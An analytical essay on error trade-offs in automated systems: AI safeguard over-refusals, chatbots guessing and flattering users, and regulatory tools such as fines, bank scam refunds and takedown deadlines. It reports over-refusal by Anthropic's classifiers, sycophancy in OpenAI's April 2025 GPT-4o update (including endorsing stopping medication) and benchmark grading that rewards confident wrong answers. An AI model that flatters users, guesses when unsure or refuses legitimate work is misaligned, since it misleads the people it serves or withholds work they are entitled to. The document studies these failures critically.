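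Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model Google has since replaced, gives changes instead of rates. Violations in the text safety test rose by 0.10 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, though Google labels the change "non-egregious". Unjustified refusals stayed "low". A reader can't tell whether violations doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% or barely moved from 10% to 10.1%. The three companies also use different prompts, graders and policies, so nobody can rank them from these documents.

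### Refusals that the rates leave out

Anthropic ran its refusal test without the guard models, or classifiers, that it uses in the finished product. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, these classifiers passed some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned them conservatively, that they would catch some harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

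Outside testers saw much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic's own figure for wrongful refusals on claude.ai was 0.59%. These figures can all be accurate, because Anthropic's test leaves out the classifiers, the 5% averages over every kind of session, and the outside tests contain many questions on the subjects the classifiers screen for.

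A customer may not notice this kind of false positive. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the response. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until outside tests showed that the model was unchanged and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since published a better measure of how much safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference in their scores measures the safeguards' effect. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, paddo reports that Fable lost 5.1 points to cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

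Anthropic has also reduced these false positives. In August it cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), though it still bars dual-use work such as virology. If the new settings stop everything Anthropic wants stopped, at least about 85% of the old blocks were false alarms, which means their precision was at most about 15%.

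In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all the harmful examples in its test and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change that lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block more defensive work than Sonnet 5's do, but Sonnet 5's missed some of the harmful searches for vulnerabilities.

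### Why a chatbot guesses

A chatbot can also err by giving a wrong answer when it should have said "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attribute this partly to how developers grade models.

A language model learns patterns from text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model, before any further training, will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

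Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Even a birthday guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a model should always guess to maximize its score.

Now let a wrong answer cost k points.

1. The expected score from answering is p × 1 − (1 − p) × k.
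2. "I don't know" scores 0, so answering pays when p > (1 − p) × k.
3. To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, choose k so that the two sides are equal at p = t. This gives **k = t / (1 − t)**.

The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This applies the earlier threshold rule to the decision to withhold an answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the model's instructions, so that it can answer at lower confidence in some tasks than in others.

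The penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show the rule applied to those results.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

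o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models have negative scores, so a model that never answered would score higher.

Some later tests penalize wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. Only three models scored above zero at its launch. Anthropic also reports a net accuracy score. It found that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

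If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, it sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Mythos 5.1 is the better model by plain accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, Mythos 5 would clearly win, because each extra wrong answer would cancel nine right ones. Someone has to choose the penalty, and one that is right for medical advice is far too strict for suggesting book titles.

The penalty also works only if a model can judge its own reliability, which is a technical problem. Under the 90% rule, a model that is right only 70% of the time when it is 90% confident would lose an average of 2 points on each such answer, and would have no way to identify which ones to withhold. Test data can also hide the problem. According to thezvi, OpenAI tests for false statements on conversations that users had flagged. Users can flag only the errors they recognise, and the most convincing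 ones are the hardest to recognise.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in The Conversation in 2025 that users would abandon ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance on, say, 30% of questions. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but if it is right, a company could know how to reduce wrong answers and still choose not to, because users see every "I don't know" but often miss a wrong answer.

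### The flattering update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. The error is a miss, since the chatbot fails to object to a bad idea. Unlike a swindler's letter, this error harms the customer, who may enjoy it at the time.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

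OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a chatbot by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to support their impression. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in The New York Times that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, and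 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too flattering.

Afterward OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good, and give testers' impressions more weight. In August 2025, it said it had significantly reduced sycophancy in GPT-5. Many users disliked the change of tone. Within days OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer.

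### Do users prefer flattery?

Experiments suggest that users often prefer flattering chatbots, at least at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

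In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in political conversations. They studied more than 3,000 people, who enjoyed chatbots that agreed with them more than chatbots that challenged them and thought the agreeable ones were less biased.

These results explain how training on ratings can produce flattery without anyone intending it. They don't show that flattery is profitable in the long run, because the experiments measured reactions to short conversations. The April update also drew public ridicule, a harm that thumbs-up ratings don't measure. Removing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

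### Commercial pressure or technical difficulty?

OpenAI already had a less flattering model and restored it in about a day, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why it launched the April update. Poor measurement partly explains it, since the company says it didn't test for sycophancy. But it did measure whether users liked the update, and according to the Times it knew how often they came back. Commercial incentives may have influenced what OpenAI measured.

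The return of GPT-4o is more direct evidence of commercial pressure, though a company could also reasonably bring back a product because its customers valued it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5%. That same month, OpenAI released an update, made with over 170 mental health experts, that it says cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. A company that cared only about usage would have little reason to add such a test, unless it feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

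The evidence that incentives decide which errors get corrected is weaker for wrong answers. Models do not accurately estimate their own reliability, and academics as well as companies create the benchmarks that reward guessing. Developers could still report the number of wrong answers beside the number of right ones without any new technology.

Anthropic's safeguards are the clearest case of a company accepting lost usage to reduce misuse, which a simple wish to maximise usage can't explain. Anthropic knowingly blocked legitimate customers and let its public model score lower than the same model with fewer restrictions. It again chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 because of their stronger cyber abilities.

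Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", so accepting more false positives also helped it launch earlier. Opus 4.8 still answered the requests that the classifiers caught, which limited the lost business. And a cyberattack or biological weapon made with its model could harm Anthropic far more than frustrating some biologists would, so caution in these fields is consistent with both self-interest and concern for the public.

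Vetting customers reduces the conflict between the two errors. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and a classifier can't always distinguish them from the question alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programmes that let biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations apply for the less restricted model. This helps the researcher without loosening the safeguards for everyone else, but it moves some of the false positives to the application stage. The refusal rates in system cards won't include a small laboratory that Anthropic wrongly rejects or that never applies.

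## Make both errors costly through fines, liability and refunds

Fear of a disaster can make a chatbot company refuse harmless requests in a few dangerous fields. Lawmakers can create a similar fear by fining deployers for misses, letting victims sue them, or making them refund what victims lost. All three measures raise what a miss costs the deployer, so the threshold rule can predict their effects, including when they will lead the deployer to act against too many honest people.

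### How large should a fine be?

In the advertising example, a wrongful ban costs the platform $190 and a miss costs it only $10, so its threshold is 95%. The best threshold for everyone is 25%. Let F be the fine for missing a fraudster, and d the share of misses for which the platform pays it.

1. A miss now costs the platform 10 + d × F on average, so its threshold is 190 / (200 + d × F).
2. For a threshold of 25%, the bottom of that fraction must be 4 × 190 = 760, so d × F must be $560.
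3. If the authorities detect and fine one miss in ten, **F = 560 / 0.1 = $5,600**.

The fine also makes accuracy worth more to the platform. The better model described earlier prevents one wrongful ban and 21 misses. Without the fine, this saves the platform only $400. With the fine, it saves $190 + 21 × $570 = $12,160, so the platform would pay the model's $1,000 price.

Now suppose legislators, to be safe, set the fine at $20,000. At the same detection rate, a miss costs the platform $2,010 and the threshold falls to 190 / 2,200, or 8.6%. Of the 1,000 advertisers, the platform might then ban 300, of whom 99 are fraudsters and 201 are honest. This catches 19 more fraudsters than the earlier policy of 120 bans, but it also bans 161 more honest businesses. The platform saves $7,600, while the total cost to everyone rises from $20,000 to $40,800, which is more than under the original system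 that missed 43 fraudsters. The total excludes fines because they only move money to the state.

A charge for wrongful bans can undo the damage by raising the threshold. If the average charge is W, the threshold is (190 + W) / (190 + W + 2,010), which equals 25% when W is $480.

| Average charge per miss | Average charge per wrongful ban | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 95% |
| $560 | $0 | 25% |
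| $2,000 | $0 | 8.6% |
| $2,000 | $480 | 25% |
| $590 | $10 | 25% |

In the last row, the platform pays exactly what each error costs other people. The row above it gives the same threshold with much larger charges, which would make the better model worth $42,880 to the platform, more than three times its value to everyone. The platform might then spend too much on accuracy or stop accepting small advertisers.

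These results depend on d, which is hard to know without an estimate of all the misses. If the authorities expect to fine one miss in ten but manage only one in 100, the $5,600 fine adds $56 to the average cost of a miss and the threshold is 74%. At one in 1,000, the threshold is 92%, almost the same as with no fine. If they fine three in ten, the threshold is 10%.

A large maximum fine in a statute is therefore weak evidence of a deployer's incentives. Meta reportedly expected fines of up to $1 billion while earning several times as much from its riskier scam ads. Raising the fine to make up for weak enforcement soon becomes impractical. If only one in 1,000 missed fraudsters led to a fine, each fine would have to be $560,000. A deployer can also lower d by fixing problems in the places regulators check.

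### British banks refund scam victims

A refund rule can get close to the right charge without anyone estimating d. If every victim in the example reclaimed the full $590 from the platform, a miss would cost the platform $600 and its threshold would be 24%. If only half of them claimed, the threshold would be 38%.

The UK has tried this with banks. In an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam, a swindler persuades someone to send money to an account the swindler controls. People in the UK lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code and refunded 68% of their customers' losses that year, while firms that hadn't signed typically refunded far less. The bank that held the swindler's account generally paid nothing.

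Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, compared the first year of the policy with 2023.

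| | Result |
|---|---|
| Value of scams | Down 21%, or £73 million a year |
| Share of losses refunded | Up from 54% to 65% |
| Total paid in refunds | Unchanged |
| Banks' other costs, such as fraud prevention and handling claims | Up £44–56 million a year |

Banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss, so their total refund bill didn't rise. The rule could therefore change their behaviour without making them pay out more overall.

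We can't be sure that the rule caused the fall, because every bank came under it at the same time, leaving no control group, and regulators were also pressing banks to tackle fraud in other ways. But the pattern across banks supports the incentive explanation. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, and so had the most to lose from the new liability, cut their rates by 52–94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this gap may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to look better the next, but interviews also support the incentive explanation. One firm outside the old code said that the prospect of refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

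The banking trade body UK Finance reported more scam claims in 2025, but its figures aren't directly comparable with the 21% fall. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment, whereas UK Finance counts claims by the date a bank closes them. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. Because of this delay, the 21% covers only scams that victims reported within six months, and the rule's effect on those reported later is still unknown. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) puts refunds in the first quarter of 2026 at £72.6 million, the highest since the rule began. This could be due to delayed claims or a rise in scams.

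Some scammers also appear to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams involving foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if slower scams fell as much as the others, its net benefit would be between −£4 million and £8 million a year, compared with £17–29 million without these adjustments. Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

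The effect on genuine payments is much less clear. Banks told Frontier Economics that they had held more payments, frozen accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money, and screened new customers more strictly. One reported that it now stops fewer genuine payments than it did at first. A consumer group described an immobile customer who relied on online banking and suffered when her bank froze her account. The financial ombudsman saw relatively few complaints about delays, but customers may not complain if they can pay another way. A separate law, in force since 30 October 2024, gives banks longer to hold suspicious payments, so the refund rule doesn't cause every delay.

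The evaluation leaves these costs out of its totals because they could not be estimated in pounds. The regulator had earlier estimated the cost of delays and extra checks at £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that would turn the net benefit of £17–29 million into a range from −£8 million to £23 million. Whether a policy meant to reduce misses has a net benefit could therefore depend on how many honest payments banks now stop.

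### How banks avoid refunds, and who else should pay

Banks can refuse a refund if the customer was careless. They rejected about 3% of claims for this reason overall, but one firm rejected more than 25%. They can also deduct up to £100 from each refund, which firms outside the old code did in 93% of cases and its former members did in 53%. Banks can't make this deduction or refuse a refund for carelessness if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam. The share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms, and differences between their customers are not the obvious explanation for so wide a range.

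After the change, the share of losses refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, partly because of differences in record-keeping. The regulator's refund rate of 88% is higher than the evaluation's 65% because it excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. A bank that wrongly rejects a claim as ineligible can therefore improve the regulator's figure but not the evaluation's.

Refunds might also make customers careless or tempt them to invent scams. Frontier Economics found no evidence of more carelessness, and banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as fraudulent, though some suspect the true share is higher. In a January 2025 survey, 24% of consumers knew about the rule and only half of scam victims sought a refund. Low awareness limits false claims, but it also means banks pay nothing for many of the scams they miss.

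Industry critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) object that the rule doesn't stop scams at their source. About 69% of the scams, accounting for 30% of the money lost, begin on online platforms, which pay nothing towards the refunds. The PSR, the UK's payments regulator, plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. This could embarrass the worst platforms, but the UK already publishes similar data about banks, and the evaluation found little sign that doing so changed how banks fight fraud.

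In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed that platforms should repay banks for refunding fraud victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This gives a platform a reason to act on reports, but less reason to search for scams that nobody has reported, and it might even prefer not to know about them. It could also remove honest advertisements that someone has wrongly reported, unless removing them costs it enough money.

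### When banks report too much

Banks also have to report possible money laundering to the authorities, who can fine a bank for failing to report a laundered payment. Reporting an honest customer, however, costs the bank little more than the paperwork. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) showed that heavy fines can then lead banks to file so many reports that investigators learn nothing from them.

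In the model, a bank can pay to monitor transactions, which gives it an imperfect signal about each one. The bank then decides which to report. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, and put more effort into transactions that are more likely to be laundering.

Here is a version with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. It marks 260 transactions as suspicious, of which 80 are laundering, and 740 as clean, of which 20 are laundering. Monitoring costs the bank $50 per transaction, and each report costs $100. If the bank reports only the transactions marked suspicious, investigators uncover 57% of the laundering the bank reports and 5% of the laundering it doesn't.

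| Fine for each unreported case that investigators uncover | What the bank reports | Laundering uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | about 19 of 100 cases |
| $19,000 to $74,000 | The 260 suspicious transactions | about 47 of 100 |
| More than $74,000 | All 1,000 transactions | about 19 of 100 |

The transactions that look clean set the upper limit on the fine. Each has a 2.7% chance of being laundering (20 in 740), and investigators would uncover it 5% of the time. At a fine of $74,000, the expected penalty for not reporting one is 0.027 × 0.05 × $74,000, or about $100, the same as the cost of a report. If the fine is higher, the bank reports every transaction. Investigators then know no more than if it had reported nothing, but the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

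The cost of monitoring sets the lower limit on the fine. Checking every transaction and reporting the suspicious ones costs an average of $76 per transaction and removes a 0.4% chance of a fine, so it pays only if the fine is at least $19,000.

Takáts proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. The fee charges banks for false positives, though they also pay it for correct reports. In the example, adding $100 to the cost of a report would double the upper limit to $148,000 but raise the lower limit only to $25,500, giving legislators more room for error. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, which would keep the incentive without taking money from the industry.

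The economist Gary Becker argued for very high fines to deter crime. Takáts departs from this because banks are informants, and excessive fines reduce the quality of their information. In his model, fines should also fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators then work harder and catch more unreported cases, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. In the advertising example, F likewise falls as d rises.

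US figures fit the prediction. The agency that receives the reports increased its total fines for reporting failures from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. After 2001, the annual increase in banks' reports more than doubled to about 44,500, while money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. The agency complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". National totals can't establish the cause, however. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases because they had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

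In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the years after a 2009 Italian reform that asked banks to use more judgement in deciding what to report as suspected money laundering. They conclude that false alarms probably increased and misses fell. But they infer the fall in misses from a theoretical model, since nobody can count the laundering that went unnoticed.

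*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) has more direct evidence on enforcement. It followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013 and compared those that authorities inspected with similar banks that weren't inspected. An inspection led to about 18% more reports. The share of reports that the authorities rated high-risk didn't change significantly, though it should have fallen if banks had simply sent in more weak reports to protect themselves.

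Both studies can be right. Italian banks might already have been reporting too much, and inspections could still have produced new reports of similar quality. The inspections also led to anything from a warning letter to a fine, so they don't show what happens when fines become extreme.

The Italian data also show that the threat of a fine may achieve little on its own. All the banks already faced penalties under the law, but Gara and colleagues found that an inspection had no clear effect on the number of reports unless the authorities followed it with action, even just a warning letter. Banks apparently took an inspection without consequences as a sign that their reporting was good enough.

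### Deadlines for taking content down

Giving platforms a deadline can also make misses costly. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from those that don't. A platform that removes an image in good faith has legal protection even if the image was lawful.

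A deadline gives the platform less time to check, so it has to decide on weaker evidence. Because of the legal protection, a mistaken removal costs it very little, say $1. Suppose the penalty for leaving up an unlawful image is $50,000 and the authorities impose it in one case in 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) The penalty then averages $50 per unlawful image left up, so the platform should remove an image if the request has at least a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being valid. A fine imposed this rarely had almost no effect in the advertising example, because wrongful bans cost the platform $190. When wrongful removals cost so little, even a remote chance of a penalty can make a deployer remove almost everything people complain about.

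The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Act partly for this reason, warning that platforms would have too little time to verify requests and that people could abuse the process to remove lawful content. Supporters can reply that intimate images spread fast and that a victim may never regain control of them. A low threshold for removing these images may also be close to the one that is best for society, because wrongly removing a consensual picture usually does far less harm than leaving up one published without consent. The argument is weaker if people use the process against news reports or political satire.

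*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long content that platforms removed as illegal in 2024 had been online. Delays ranged from days to weeks, and occasionally reached a year. The study then simulated how such posts spread among about 10,000 users. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw illegal content, while removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference.

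In the simulation, illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, so the exact reductions are uncertain. The simulated delay also starts at posting, whereas a legal deadline usually starts when someone complains. A 48-hour deadline would do little to limit the spread of a post that nobody reports for three weeks.

Evidence of over-removal is harder to interpret. Truong and colleagues cite data on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages during two weeks in summer 2023. Of the three countries, only Germany then had a general rule requiring large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint.

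| | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Facebook, France | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| YouTube, France | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The comment figures don't show how many legal comments disappeared because of the deadline. They include comments that users deleted themselves, and many others may have been legal but against the platform's rules, such as spam. Critics of deadlines can point to Germany's high share of legal comments and to the many that disappeared from YouTube there, but Facebook lost a smaller share of comments in Germany than in France. A better test would compare the same platform's wrongful removals before and after a deadline took effect, using independent reviewers and excluding comments that users deleted.

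The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" rather than by a fixed deadline. This leaves time to check difficult cases, but it also makes it harder for a regulator to prove that a platform was too slow.

### Charge for wrongful bans and removals

In the advertising example, the platform already bears most of the cost of a wrongful ban, so a charge for misses is enough to correct its threshold. Many deployers bear a much smaller share. Suppose a wrongful ban still costs $200 in total, but the platform bears only $20 and the advertiser bears $180. If the platform had to refund every fraud victim in full, its threshold would be 20 / 620, or about 3%, even though the best threshold for everyone would still be 25%. Making the platform also pay the advertiser $180 for each wrongful ban would bring its threshold back to 25%.

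The most direct way to do this is compensation. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its obligations under the Act. But an honest mistake isn't necessarily a breach, and few people would go to court over a deleted post. If only one wronged advertiser in 20 wins compensation, each award would have to be $3,600 for the platform to pay an average of $180 per wronged advertiser. Paying winners 20 times their loss would also attract weak claims.

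The independent dispute bodies under Article 21 are a cheaper route, because they charge users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform has to pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but it normally can't recover its own costs from the user if it wins. Because the platform may pay either way, the fee is more of a charge on disputes than on errors. The platform can save money by making fewer mistakes, but also by making the dispute process hard to find.

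The amounts are also too small to change much. If each dispute cost a platform €100 (an invented figure), the roughly 10,200 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made in a year would have cost the platforms about €1 million in total. In the advertising example, if one wronged advertiser in 20 triggered a $100 fee, the average cost of a wrongful ban would rise by $5. With the excessive $20,000 fine in place, that would raise the threshold from 8.6% to 8.8%.

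The fee also applies to disputes about content that a platform left up. This is fair, but it gives the platform a reason to prefer whichever error people dispute less. If campaigners dispute thousands of hateful posts that were left up and few people dispute removals, the platform can pay less in fees by removing more posts.

A charge for false positives has to keep rising with their number, unlike WISeR's quality adjustment, which stops at a 10% cut in payment. Deployers can also respond by switching to a milder action that isn't charged, such as hiding a post from most users instead of deleting it. An overseer should apply the charge to these substitutes too.

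### Compare fines, liability and refunds

| | Fines | Liability in court | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to establish | How often the authorities catch misses, and what errors cost the deployer | That the deployer was at fault and caused the loss | That the case qualifies, and how much the victim lost |
| Who gets the money | The state | The victim, minus legal costs | The victim |
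| How the deployer can avoid paying | Hide misses, delay, or clean up only where regulators look | Rely on legal immunity or its terms of service, or outlast the victim | Reject claims, discourage them, or classify them as outside the rule |
| Main cause of excessive flagging | A fine set too high | Unpredictable damages | Wrongful blocks that cost the deployer little |

Paying victims is fair, and it gives them a reason to report misses that the authorities would never find. Fines give victims no such reason, and they give the state an interest in the revenue, which can distort enforcement, as Michigan's automated fraud penalties showed. Sending fines to a separate fund would reduce this problem.

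Refunds work best when the loss is a sum of money and the victim knows who should have stopped it. Most victims of a swindler's chatbot-written letter don't know who should have stopped it, and no refund can undo a wrongful arrest. Courts can deal with serious harms like wrongful arrest, where one victim's loss justifies the expense of a case, but they are a poor remedy for thousands of small losses.

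For small losses that victims can't trace, a fine may be the only practical choice, and the regulator can avoid guessing d by checking a random sample. If it checks 1% of the accounts that the advertising platform let through and recognises every fraudster among them, d is 1%, and the right fine for each one it finds is $56,000. It can also multiply the misses in the sample by 100 and charge $560 for each, for the same total. The platform can't lower that total by hiding misses unless it knows in advance which accounts the regulator will check.

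## Set error targets and check them from outside

A regulator who samples a platform's decisions can learn how often the platform errs, but also needs a standard to compare that rate with. An *error target* is an error rate that a deployer commits to in advance and that others can check. Most published rates aren't targets. A platform that reports 3% wrongful removals in one half-year and 6% in the next has disclosed that its performance got worse, but it hasn't broken a commitment. If it had committed to 3% beforehand, a regulator could fine it for reaching 6%.

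A deployer can easily meet a target for one kind of error by making more of the other. Here are the precision and recall of the four advertising policies from the earlier example:

| Policy | Precision | Recall | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban nobody | – | 0% | $60,000 |
| Original system | 95% | 57% | $26,400 |
| Lower threshold | 67% | 80% | $20,000 |
| Better model | 97.5% | 78% | $13,600 |

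A target of 95% precision alone would permit the original system and forbid the lower threshold, even though the lower threshold does less harm overall. If the regulator adds a target of 75% recall, only the better model meets both, so the platform has to improve its accuracy instead of trading one error for the other. If no better model exists, no system can meet both targets, and the regulator should choose targets close to what the lower threshold achieves.

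### What a platform's own records can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* how to test a target using records that a platform already holds. Their work is purely theoretical, and they didn't test the method on any platform's records, including Meta's.

In their example, a platform sets a target of at most 3% wrongful removals and removes a million posts. It later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal.

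1. Each reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and no removal counts twice.
2. In each case, a reviewer applied the same rule to the same evidence and decided that the removal was wrong.
3. The 47,000 are therefore all wrongful removals. There may be more, because some wronged users never appealed and others lost.
4. At least 47,000 of the million removals, or 4.7%, were wrong, so the platform missed its target.

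The platform could claim to have met the target of at most 30,000 wrongful removals only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, about 36.2%, were themselves mistakes.

The calculation works even though only some users appeal, because it gives a minimum that further reversals can only raise. The overseer also doesn't have to wait for all the appeals. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals will pass 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, and one heading for 150,000 will pass it at 20%.

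Confirmed user reports do the same for misses. Suppose users report 140,000 posts that the system let pass, and the platform agrees that the posts broke its rules. Even if all one million removals were correct, the system caught 1,000,000 of at least 1,140,000 violations, so its recall is at most 87.7%. Leaving out the 47,000 reversed removals lowers the maximum to 87.2%.

A recall target of 95% would allow about 52,600 misses for a million correct removals. The platform therefore fell short of the target unless more than 62% of the confirmed reports were mistaken. This check did not require labeling a large random sample of unflagged posts.

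### What breaks the check

The removals and the reversals have to come from the same set of decisions. Some of the reversals a platform makes in March will be of posts it removed in February. Its records may also mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most likely explanation when a platform fails the check, so an overseer should rule it out first. A platform that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't know which decisions its published precision describes.

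The limit on recall is less reliable because it has to count violations that any other team or system removed. Suppose a separate system had correctly removed another 2 million posts of the same kind. The maximum recall would then be 3,000,000 out of 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the platform might have met its 95% target.

Granted appeals can also overstate the number of wrongful removals. Some reviewers restore a post whenever they are in doubt, or because the user has supplied new context. Neither reason shows that the original removal was wrong on the evidence available at the time. An overseer can have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of granted appeals to see how many were granted for these reasons.

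The check becomes circular if a platform defines accuracy as the share of its decisions that nobody overturned. With 47,000 reversals, accuracy by this definition is 95.3%. If the platform had refused half of those appeals, measured accuracy would rise to 97.65% and appear to meet a 97% target, even though 23,500 users would have lost appeals they deserved to win. The DSA lets platforms use such a definition, although they must disclose their method.

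### Why passing proves nothing

Refusing appeals or making them hard to find defeats the check even when the platform defines accuracy properly, because both lower the minimum error rate that reversals establish without correcting any removals. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, and the check can't reveal a breach of a 3% target however badly the system performs. Agarwal and colleagues would label such a result "uninformative" under a rule fixed before anyone sees the data. Reviewers who misapply the policy in the same way as the software will also uphold its mistakes.

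The overseer should compare a random audit directly with the platform's error target. Comparing the audit with the number of reversals tests the audit more than the platform. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 6% of them are wrong, and an audit correctly puts the rate between 5% and 7%. Comparing that range with the platform's 3% target shows that the platform has missed it by a wide margin. But 47,000 reversals would look unremarkable next to the audit, which allows for up to 70,000 wrongful removals. If reversals exceeded 70,000, the most likely causes would be a faulty audit or mismatched records.

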